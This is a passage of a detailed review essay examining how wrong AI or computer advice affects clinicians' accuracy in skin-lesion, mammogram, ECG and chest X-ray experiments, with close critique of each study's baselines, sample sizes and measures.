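The 21-point loss is the study's best-known result, but laypeople lost 14.6 points even without an explanation. The further loss of 6.5 points could be due to chance. After adjustment for differences between participants, the language model's additional effect plausibly ranges from about 14 points of harm to 1 point of benefit. The evidence is somewhat better that the explanations widened the gap between results with correct and wrong labels (P = .03).

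The physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses in order of preference. Ten of the photographs showed one of four conditions that doctors tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a type of skin lymphoma. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time, and their list included the correct diagnosis 16.1% of the time. AI support raised the first figure by 21.5 percentage points and the second by 43.5.

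When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of the physicians' first choices barely changed. The estimated effects ranged from 0 to 2.1 points, and none was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors.

That conclusion is too strong, because the physicians gave very few right first answers that wrong advice could have overturned. Each physician saw two or three wrong labels, and only about half answered before seeing the AI's label, so there were probably about 22 such answers. If the physicians were right at first on 11.5% of the wrong-advice images and then abandoned about 34% of those right answers, as Goddard's doctors seem to have done, their accuracy would have fallen by only 4 points. The experiment could easily have missed a fall of that size.

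Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. Nearly nine in ten first choices were wrong before the AI gave any advice, so most adoptions of a wrong label would have replaced a diagnosis that was already wrong. Accuracy would also not change if a physician kept the correct diagnosis in first place and added the AI's wrong one below it.

The physicians were willing to use the AI's suggestions. The AI was right on about 80% of the images of the four main conditions, so an overall rise of 43.5 points in the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis means a rise of roughly 54 points when its label was correct. The physicians may have filtered out some wrong labels, since a condition is easier to recognise once it has been named. To find out how well they did so, researchers would need to count how often the AI's wrong diagnosis appeared on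 the lists.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives some support to the idea that experience protects against wrong advice. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also found more "deferential" participants among the students, defined as people who gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. But this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge, so groups that know less will tend to look more deferential however they treat the advice. For example, a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would, given two images with wrong advice, still get both wrong 78% of the time.

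The same measure provides the main evidence on whether committing to an answer first helps. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to answer before or after seeing the AI's label, the comparison needed to test the anchoring objection to before-and-after experiments. Among laypeople, the share who were deferential was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's label came first, but the differences were not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 percentage points, for those who saw language-model explanations. With about 19 physicians in each combination of order and display, that is a difference of three or four people.

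Final accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who answered before seeing the AI's output and those who saw it first. However, the researchers hid the output before the second group gave their final answers, which may have weakened its influence. The experiment suggests that answering first offers some protection, but it was too small to show how much.

### Why the results differ

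Some general practitioners did far worse with wrong labels than Xu's physicians appeared to. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool, and only 10% correctly disagreed with it when it was wrong. The 10% is a share of doctors rather than of answers, and the other 90% includes doctors who would have misdiagnosed the lesions anyway.

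Even so, the wrong advice probably made these doctors considerably less accurate. Before they saw the AI's answer, they were 73.6% accurate on the lesions it classified correctly. The lesions it got wrong may have been harder, but the doctors' unaided accuracy on them would have to have been close to 10% for the advice to have done no harm.

Both experiments tested generalists, so the difficulty of the images may explain much of the difference in their results. Wrong advice can reduce accuracy more among doctors who can diagnose most lesions unaided than among those who can diagnose only one in nine, because the second group has few correct answers to change. Measuring accuracy alone can therefore make clinicians seem most resistant to wrong advice on the cases they understand least.

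Specialist knowledge seems to help, since general practitioners who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting the fictitious tool's errors. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway*, an overview of existing reviews, reports that AI assistance raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but expert dermatologists' only from 84.2% to 86.3%. Generalists' specificity fell by 6.3%, while experts' held steady or improved. These figures combine correct and incorrect advice, so they show that AI changes generalists' decisions more, but not how often it misleads them.

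The plausibility of the wrong label probably matters too. Küper and colleagues reversed the AI's answer on randomly chosen images, so a lesion that looked plainly harmless could have received a high malignancy rating. Xu and colleagues used a real classifier's mistakes. Real classifiers often err on lesions that resemble the wrong class, such as an irregular mole that looks like melanoma. If clinicians find those errors harder to spot, the 14.4% from Küper's experiment may be too low for a working system. But the five images in that experiment were already difficult for the dermatologists, so some of the reversed ratings may have seemed plausible.

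The display may also have made Küper's dermatologists less likely to switch, because it showed the AI's rating beside their own without giving reasons, and they could keep their answer by doing nothing. Explanations can improve specialists' overall accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation added. These averages do not show whether the explanations helped them reject wrong predictions or accept correct ones. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The physicians in his study gained least from the language model's explanations, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the label and confidence alone, although that difference could be due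 to chance.

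## Mammogram readings with incorrect computer output

A radiologist reading a mammogram decides whether the woman needs further tests, and often records the decision as a category in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means the image shows nothing of note, and category 2 means it shows something clearly benign. Category 3 means probably benign, and the usual response is another image about six months later. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) normally lead to a biopsy. Categories 0 and 6 cover incomplete examinations and cancers already confirmed by biopsy. A category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, as the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) notes in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Mistaking a 1 for a 2 does not affect the woman's care, but a cancer placed in category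 3 instead of 4 can be diagnosed months late.

*Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, distinguishes computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious regions for the radiologist to judge, from computer-aided diagnosis, which labels a finding benign or malignant. People often confuse the two because both are abbreviated as CAD. Some recent products do both. *An additional set of eyes*, published by Healthcare in Europe, describes one that assigns the whole examination to a risk class and prints a score beside each region it marks.

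A tool that names categories always gives the radiologist a wrong answer to copy when it errs, whereas a marking tool that misses a cancer shows no sign of the error. To guard against this, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret the images before looking at the marks and not to dismiss a finding because the software left it unmarked.

### Suggested categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with 27 radiologists. They grouped the radiologists by experience and compared how often they chose the correct BI-RADS category when the computer suggested the correct one and when it suggested a wrong one.

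| Readers | Number | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Both percentages in each row come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so the drop between them does not measure how much incorrect suggestions raised error above the unaided rate. The inexperienced readers' results are also easy to misquote, because they were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and wrong 80.2% of the time when it was incorrect.

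When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference, and all three groups chose the suggested category about four times in five. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers gave the correct answer 19.8% of the time, so they followed the suggestion at most 80.2% of the time. They may therefore have followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often. The very experienced readers followed correct suggestions 82.3% of the time but wrong ones at most 54.5% of the time, so they had some ability to tell which suggestions to reject that the less experienced readers lacked. However, there were only five very experienced readers, and each saw 12 wrong suggestions.

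The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their average score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0 for these suggestions, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings. Dratsch and colleagues, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, think this may make them more vulnerable to incorrect suggestions.

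The ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust, and no patient's care depended on the readers' answers. The later errors could have reduced that trust, but only if the readers noticed them.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, including Dratsch, ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023). They recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each rated both breasts in 15 mammograms, which gave 2,760 ratings. The researchers again invented the suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong. Six were off by one category and two were off by two categories. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half were too low.

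In this experiment, radiologists had to click a button to see the computer's suggestion, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms. Their ratings were correct 78% of the time when they had seen a correct suggestion, 28% when they had seen a wrong one, and 61% when they had not looked.

The 61% is the closest figure in either experiment to an unaided accuracy rate. Taken at face value, it would mean that wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 33 points and correct ones raised it by 17. But the radiologists chose when to look at the suggestions, and the cases they judged alone may have been easier. Most of the ratings they got right without looking were for breasts in category 2 or 5, at the ends of the scale. If they would have scored below 61% unaided on the other cases, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by less than 33 points. However, they also spent less time on the cases they judged alone,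 so haste may have caused some of their errors there, and 61% may understate their unaided accuracy.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested whether explanations would help radiologists catch wrong suggestions. One group saw only the suggested category, another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a chart showing how features such as the shape and density of a mass had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. Neither the heatmap nor the chart made a significant difference to their errors. In parallel groups, videos about the strengths or weaknesses of medical AI made no significant difference either.

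Unusually, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, colouring the area most likely to be abnormal. A real system that misreads a mammogram would probably highlight the wrong area, so its heatmap could do more harm than these did.

The same researchers found no effect of experience, which seems to contradict Dratsch's result, but the way they measured error may explain this. They give an average error of 0.05 of a category for radiologists with little experience of AI and 0.06 for those with much experience, with standard deviations above 0.8. Averages so close to zero suggest that overly high ratings cancelled out overly low ones. On such a measure, a radiologist would score zero whether they copied all eight wrong suggestions or rejected them all. If the researchers also used it to compare the other groups, their experiment is weak evidence that experience and heatmaps make no difference.

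When the suggested category was too low, 73% of the radiologists' ratings were too low, and when it was too high, 58% were too high. This difference could come from a single image rather than from false reassurance misleading radiologists more than false alarm does. There were only four suggestions of each kind, and the radiologists largely ignored one of the high ones, for the left breast in the tenth mammogram. If nobody followed that suggestion, the radiologists followed the other three high ones about 77% of the time.

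### Cancers that the software left unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial marking tool from Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the tool and again with it six weeks later. The tool scores regions for suspicion from 0 to 100 and marked every region that scored 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the tool had misread. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

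For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found 10 of these cancers alone and 5 or 6 with the tool. Because the same readers judged the same cases both ways, the 32-point difference is an excess error.

Readers' accuracy improved, however, on the 14 normal mammograms with false marks. Median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, which means the typical reader correctly cleared 5 or 6 of the 14 women instead of 3.

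The researchers tracked the readers' eyes during both rounds. On cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with AI, slightly fewer than the 0.47 without it. On normal mammograms with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Correct output did not change how readers looked at the images. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, conclude that readers searched less when the tool failed to highlight the right area, and looked more superficially at false marks.

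These changes in gaze are only about 4% to 6%, which seems small beside the loss of nearly half the cancers. Readers may have missed cancers partly because they searched less, but they may also have looked at a cancer, seen that the tool had not marked it, and decided it was harmless. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare how long each reader looked at the cancer itself in the two rounds.

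All ten readers worked without AI first, so the effect of the tool can't be separated from the effect of anything else that changed over the six weeks. Memory is unlikely to explain the fall in sensitivity, since readers who remembered a cancer from the first round would have found more of them in the second. A more serious possibility is that readers became more reluctant to recall women for tests, perhaps because they had recalled so many the first time. The fall in sensitivity and the rise in specificity both mean that they recalled fewer women in the second round, and greater reluctance would produce both results even if readers ignored the tool.

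The other cases cannot show whether readers were more reluctant in general, because correct marks on the remaining 26 cancers would offset any such reluctance and six normal mammograms without marks are too few to reveal it. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against a general reluctance, because a general change in how readers approached the task should have altered their gaze on every kind of case.

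Taib and colleagues could have measured how much their readers' assessments changed on their own by having them repeat the reading without AI. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* included such a repeat, in which four radiologists classified 200 breast images and classified them again unaided six weeks later, before the next stage of the study. Taib and colleagues could also have given half of their readers the tool first.

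The study had only ten readers, but their sensitivity fell very consistently. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a P value of 0.002 for the fall. That is about the lowest value ten readers can produce on the paired test the researchers used, so probably every reader found fewer of the 14 cancers. It is less clear whether sensitivity would fall as much for 14 other cancers that the tool had missed, or whether the result would hold for another company's product.

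The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases (47%), and two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. The high proportion of cancers does not explain the change between rounds, because the readers saw the same cases in both, but it does mean that the 32-point figure cannot be applied to screening as a whole. AI support raised the total number of cancers found in the randomised MASAI screening trial, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. A tool can do this even if readers find fewer of the cancers that it misses.

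Averaging results over mostly correct computer output can also hide the effect of incorrect output. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists had similar sensitivity and reading times when they read 150 screening mammograms with and without another commercial product.

### The same pattern twenty years earlier

Researchers first reported this effect in mammography with much older software. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used R2 ImageChecker, which placed about two marks per case on average. A British trial of this tool had found no significant effect on readers' average accuracy. To measure how often readers missed a cancer that the software had also missed, Alberdi and colleagues built a set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer.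 The software had correctly marked only 10 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers judged the set with the marks visible.

The readers found only 52% of the cancers. To test whether the software had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same cases without the software.

| Cases | What the software marked | Correct decisions without software | Correct decisions with software |
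|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers | The cancer | 90% | 81% |
| 11 cancers | Only other areas | 66% | 53% |
| 9 cancers | Nothing | 46% | 21% |
| 12 normal | Normal tissue | 87% | 92% |
| 18 normal | Nothing | 88% | 94% |

For cancers with no marks at all, readers with the software were wrong 79% of the time, compared with 54% for readers without it, a difference of 25 percentage points. After six experienced readers reviewed the cancers with their locations revealed, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the 30 were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers correctly recalled 54% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 33% with it.

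The researchers planned the comparison only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The table suggests that the groups differed in more than the software. Readers who had the software also found fewer of the cancers that it marked correctly, where it should have helped them. They cleared more of the normal cases as well, whether or not these had false marks. They thus recalled fewer women in every category, as in the second round of the Lunit experiment.

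The odds of recall indicate roughly how much of the loss this general difference could explain. They were roughly half as high with the software as without it for correctly marked cancers, wrongly marked cancers and both kinds of normal case, and about a third as high for cancers with no marks. The absence of marks therefore seems to have reduced recall further, but by less than the 25-point gap suggests. Having the software may also have made readers more cautious about recall in general, in which case it caused part of the general difference too.

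The readers with the software had all used it in the British trial. Each earlier set of 60 cases had contained only one or two cancers that the software had not marked, and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The readers had learned that an unmarked mammogram was usually normal, and nobody warned them that this was less true of the new set. Only ten completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful because fewer were distracting.

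The researchers had told the readers to study the films in the usual way and treat the computer's marks as an addition. That instruction resembles the American rule about reading the films first, and it did not prevent the losses. But the readers did not have to record a decision before they saw the marks, so there is no way to know how closely they followed the instruction.

### Missing marks compared with false ones

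With the software, readers in both experiments did worse on cancers it left unmarked and better on normal cases it falsely marked. One reason may be that readers can check a false mark by looking at the spot, and dismiss it if they see ordinary tissue. They did this often with older software. In one study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. When a mark is missing, readers have no particular spot to check and must search the whole image without help.

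Readers also learn about the two mistakes at different speeds. Further tests soon show that a marked area was harmless. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that a missed cancer comes to light only if it shows up on a later scan or the patient develops symptoms. Readers therefore see far more evidence of false marks than of cancers the computer failed to mark.

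Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, say that relying on the absence of marks is arguably rational, since unmarked cases are nearly always normal. They reanalysed the British trial and found that readers who had been unsure about a normal case without the software tended to move towards the correct decision with it. Clearing doubtful cases because they are unmarked would spare some healthy women unnecessary tests, but it would also miss unmarked cancers. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial on the Lunit experiment Hall quotes, warns that once even experienced readers are used to a tool working well, they may overlook a drop in its performance, for example after a software update.

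According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, an incorrect mark can draw a reader's search away from the rest of the image, so that she never sees the cancer, or change her judgement of something she has already seen. In one experiment it describes, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when an incorrect mark was present. Alberdi and colleagues likewise suspected that some of their readers had noticed an abnormality and then reinterpreted it because the software had not marked it.

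The evidence that readers resist false marks is weaker than the evidence that missing marks cause harm. In the Lunit experiment, readers working alone cleared only 3 of the 14 normal mammograms that later carried false marks, so specificity could have fallen by at most 21 percentage points even if they had believed every mark. Sensitivity for the unmarked cancers could have fallen by as much as 71 points.

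The scores beside the marks may also matter. AuntMinnie reproduces one normal mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it without the tool, but only two did with it. Taib and colleagues count such a case as a false positive because the score was at least 10%, but readers who were already worried may have taken a score of 35% as a sign that the mammogram was probably normal. A false mark with a score of 90% might have affected them very differently.

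Other research shows that false marks do influence readers. For *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues went back to the British trial and recorded which spots each reader had marked as suspicious. The trial's 50 readers had seen every case both with and without the software, in random order, so this comparison avoids the main weaknesses of the two experiments above. The researchers examined the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. If the software had not correctly marked a cancerous spot, readers were 3.7 percentage points less likely to judge it suspicious with the software than without it. If the software had marked a harmless spot, they were 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious.

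When readings are scored by individual spot, false marks misled readers at least as much as missing ones. The effect on patients may still differ, because all of these women had cancer, and a reader who suspected the wrong spot might still have recalled the right woman. About 13.5% of the recalls in this group were based on something other than the cancer. Such recalls may also help explain why readers in the 2004 experiment missed fewer of the cancers with misplaced marks than of those with no marks.

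The 3.7-point effect is also far smaller than the 25- and 32-point effects in the experiments built around missed cancers. Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement, because a cancer can have several suspicious features and a reader needs to notice only one to recall the woman. The cancers in the later sets may also have been harder to detect, which would have made readers more dependent on the software. Still, the best-controlled comparison produced the smallest effect, which is a reason to treat the larger figures as upper estimates.

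*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* found that readers were more likely to recall healthy women whose mammograms had marks, and that larger marks were associated with more recalls. But software tends to mark tissue that looks abnormal, so readers might have recalled many of these women without it. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) summarise earlier research as showing that both misses and false alarms increase when the software fails. They suggest that marks laid over the image may make this worse by capturing attention and covering part of the tissue.

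Experienced readers probably cope better with false marks than with missing ones when they decide whether to recall a woman, though the size of the difference is unknown. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for false alarms given as a suggested category. Dratsch's inexperienced readers were particularly prone to follow suggestions that were too high, and in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, more than half of the ratings after such suggestions were also too high. A mark leaves the radiologist to judge the spot, but a suggested category already includes a judgement, which she can enter without finding anything on the image to support it.

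## Electrocardiogram and chest X-ray experiments with wrong computer readings

The computer reading printed on an electrocardiogram (ECG) gives the doctor a conclusion, as a suggested mammogram category does, but doctors have had ECG readings for much longer than AI for images. Computers processed an estimated 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs recorded in the United States in 1983, according to Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989), in *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians*. Nearly all ECG machines now print a reading, and ECG experiments provide some of the oldest evidence on how doctors respond to wrong computer advice.

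The printed readings still contain many errors. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) found mistakes in about 39% of the automatic readings for 526 patients. Doctors don't catch all such mistakes. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Swedish primary care physicians left 36 of 89 false computer diagnoses uncorrected.

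Grauer and colleagues ran an early before-and-after test. Two primary care physicians and two ECG experts each read 115 tracings from patients admitted to a Florida hospital in early 1984. They then saw the computer's reading and could revise their own. The primary care physicians made 132 changes, and 90% of these brought them closer to the computer. Half of the changes brought them closer to the experts, 17% took them further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

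The 17% is a share of all changes, whether or not the computer was right, so it does not measure how often readers adopted wrong advice. The standard was also weak, because the two experts agreed completely on only 25 of the 115 tracings. The experts revised their own readings in 39% of tracings, almost as often as the primary care physicians (45%). Grauer and colleagues suspected that committing to an answer first had made their readers defensive, which is the anchoring objection to before-and-after designs.

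### How often doctors make the computer's mistake unaided

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) measured the effects of correct and incorrect computer readings separately in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*. In their randomised crossover trial, 30 internal medicine residents read 23 ECGs, and each resident worked both with and without the computer readings. Cardiologists had decided beforehand what each ECG showed.

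| Measure | Without printout | With printout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings read correctly where the printout was right | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 points |
| Findings read correctly where the printout was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 points |
| Agreement with the wrong printout | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 points |

The residents agreed with wrong printouts about two-thirds of the time when they could see them. But they also gave the computer's wrong answer 34.6% of the time when they had not seen it, so about half of the apparent adoption was agreement that would have occurred without the printout. Some tracings look like the wrong diagnosis, and both people and software misread them.

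The 34.6% is the right baseline because it measures how often the same residents made the same mistake on the same tracings. Their unaided error rate of 43.3% includes every kind of mistake, so comparing the 67.7% with that rate would understate the printout's effect.

The residents' agreement with the computer rose by 33 percentage points, but their accuracy fell by only 8, a drop that could be due to chance (P = 0.13). One likely reason is that some residents would have made a different mistake without the printout, so copying the computer's mistake did not lower their score. The two measures also have different bases. The 48.3% of findings read correctly and the 67.7% agreement with wrong printouts add up to more than 100%, so a resident could evidently score on both, for example by naming a true finding and adding a false one from the printout.

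### Nine thousand readings by junior doctors

A much larger ECG experiment produced a similar pattern. For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 junior doctors at a Czech university hospital read the same 100 ECGs in three rounds, four weeks apart. Half were training in cardiology and half in other branches of internal medicine. In one round they had no advice. In another, each ECG came with a single proposed diagnosis, which the doctor could confirm or replace with her own. The researchers had deliberately made half of these proposals wrong. In the last round, the doctors chose from four proposals, one of which was always correct.

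Cardiology trainees agreed with 30.7% of the wrong single proposals and the other trainees with 42.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.13). Both groups agreed with nearly nine in ten of the correct proposals, so they could often tell correct proposals from wrong ones. These rates have no baseline like the one in Tsai's trial. Some trainees would have written the same wrong diagnosis without seeing it, and how many depends on how plausible the researchers' wrong proposals were.

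Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) analysed the same 9,000 readings in *Automation bias in medicine*. They report that wrong proposals lowered accuracy by 43.20% among cardiology trainees and 58.95% among the others. In an earlier paper by the same team, *Data analysis of diagnostic accuracies in 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation*, cardiology trainees gave fully correct readings 48.9% of the time and the others 35.9%. If those are the unaided rates, the 58.95% drop cannot be in percentage points, because it is larger than the second group's unaided accuracy.

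In the statistical model that Novotny and colleagues fitted, the odds of a correct reading were 1.4 times as high without any proposal as with a wrong one. As a rough estimate, if the two groups of trainees began with an accuracy of 48.9% and 35.9%, wrong proposals would have lowered it to about 41% and 29%, a loss of 7 or 8 percentage points in each group.

In the same model, the odds of a correct reading were almost 11 times as high with a correct proposal as with a wrong one, which corresponds to accuracy gaps of about 48 and 53 points. Bond's figures of 43 and 59 are fairly close, so they probably measure the same gap, most of which is the benefit of correct advice. They could instead be relative falls from unaided accuracy, in which case the excess error would be about 21 points in each group. The model also adjusts for the doctors' confidence, which the proposals affected, and this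 weakens its estimate.

If the lower estimate is right, wrong ECG advice affects which mistakes doctors make more than how many. This is possible because doctors often misread ECGs on their own. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a review of 78 studies that found pooled accuracy of 56% among residents and 75% among cardiologists and cardiology trainees.

Novotny and colleagues suggest that ECG machines should print several possible diagnoses instead of one, because this may discourage doctors from settling on the first suggestion. In their model, the odds of a correct reading were 4.4 times as high with four proposals as with a single wrong one. But the four always included the correct diagnosis, which a real machine could not guarantee. All the doctors also saw the four proposals in the last round, after they had seen the tracings twice. The experiment does not show what would happen if all four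 proposals were wrong.

### The same reading but a different treatment

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, measured how residents read an ECG and how they would treat the patient. They gave 105 internal and emergency medicine residents a short description of a patient with chest pain and a single ECG. The patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart (Little White Coats, *Article review*, 2010). Residents drew their handouts from a concealed stack, in which some handouts had no computer reading and others had a wrong one citing acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

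The wrong printout had no significant effect on how the residents read the ECG (P = 0.62). But 30% of the residents with the printout recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through narrowed or blocked arteries, compared with 10% of those without it. The excess error in treatment was therefore 20 percentage points, which a study that recorded only diagnoses would have missed.

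The difference was larger among the 48 residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia. In that group, 54% of those with the printout recommended revascularisation, compared with 25% of those without it. Many of these residents would probably have misread the ECG anyway, and the printout then matched their reading. This resembles the false confirmation that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathologists. A doctor who already suspects ischaemia may feel sure enough to recommend an invasive procedure once she sees that the computer's reading matches her own.

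That explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. The subgroups appear to be small, as the published percentages and P value are consistent with 15 of 28 residents with the printout and 5 of 20 without it. The printout may also have affected which residents read the ECG as ischaemia, which would make the subgroups not comparable. The 30% and 10% figures avoid this problem because they include everyone.

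The printout may still have affected the reading, despite the P value of 0.62. With about 50 residents in each group, the margin of error is roughly 19 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Southern and Arnsten also used only one ECG. Pericarditis and a heart attack can look alike on an ECG but need different treatment, so this case may be unusually likely to reveal an effect on treatment. A wrong printout might make no difference to the patient on an ECG where the likely mistakes all lead to the same treatment.

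### Chest X-ray advice labelled as AI or human

Experiments with chest X-rays have used newer kinds of advice, but not all of them measured how clinicians did without advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared advice from a computer with advice from a colleague. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each diagnosed eight patients online, using a chest X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct for six patients and wrong for two.

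Human experts had prepared all the advice. The researchers told some participants that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and told the others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They said both sources performed as well as experts. The wrong suggestions came with plausible descriptions of what the X-ray supposedly showed.

The AI or human label made no significant difference to the diagnoses of either group, although radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from AI. Doctors' stated opinions of a system may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the label, though, because the odds of a correct answer could plausibly have been about twice as high under one label as under the other.

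Gaube and colleagues report the shares of participants who always or never gave a wrong answer after wrong advice, and we used these to calculate how often each group accepted it. Among radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong suggestions, 28.3% rejected both, and the other 44.2% accepted one, for a total of 137 acceptances in 276 opportunities. The table's rates for correct advice are approximate and come from adding the reported differences in accuracy.

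| Group | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | About 90% | 49.6% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | About 75% | 62.2% |

The radiologists accepted correct advice about 40 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with a difference of only about 13 points for the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues conclude that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice, which describes the other physicians better than the radiologists. Expertise helped the radiologists both reject wrong advice and accept correct advice more often.

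Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion received credit for a correct diagnosis, even if their own diagnosis was also wrong. These rates therefore exclude errors that did not match the advice, which makes them an unusually direct measure of agreement with it, but they understate how often patients received a wrong diagnosis.

These experiments don't show how many participants would have made the same mistake alone, because everyone received advice. Some of the X-rays had abnormalities in places where doctors often miss them, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A doctor who overlooks a collapsed lung may accept a wrong suggestion because she has found nothing to contradict it. In Tsai's trial, participants gave the computer's wrong answer half as often when they hadn't seen it, but that proportion may not hold here.

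The way the researchers asked for a diagnosis may also have encouraged agreement. They asked participants whether they agreed with the suggestion, and those who disagreed had to type an alternative. But participants first had to rate how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were and how much they trusted the source, which may have made them examine the advice more critically than they would at work.

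Gaube and colleagues call doctors who accepted both wrong suggestions "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical", and argue that some doctors are consistently easy to mislead. Two wrong suggestions per person are too few to establish this. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, about a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both. The actual shares were only slightly higher. The shares among the other physicians were also close to what chance would produce. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible, which is what we would expect if the category mostly reflected luck.

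### False reassurance and false alarms on the same X-rays

Gaube's experiment lacks an unaided comparison, but a much smaller study includes one. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions between September 2020 and January 2022. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. For each one, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

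The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray had a label of "normal" or "abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud. The radiologists believed the labels came from several AI programs, but a researcher had chosen them. The labels were wrong for 12 X-rays. Four X-rays of patients with cancer were labeled "normal", and eight of healthy patients were labeled "abnormal".

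In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would be kept on file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session, they again said it would be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray with an "abnormal" label. The table shows errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels.

| Session | Cancers not sent for CT | Healthy patients sent for CT |
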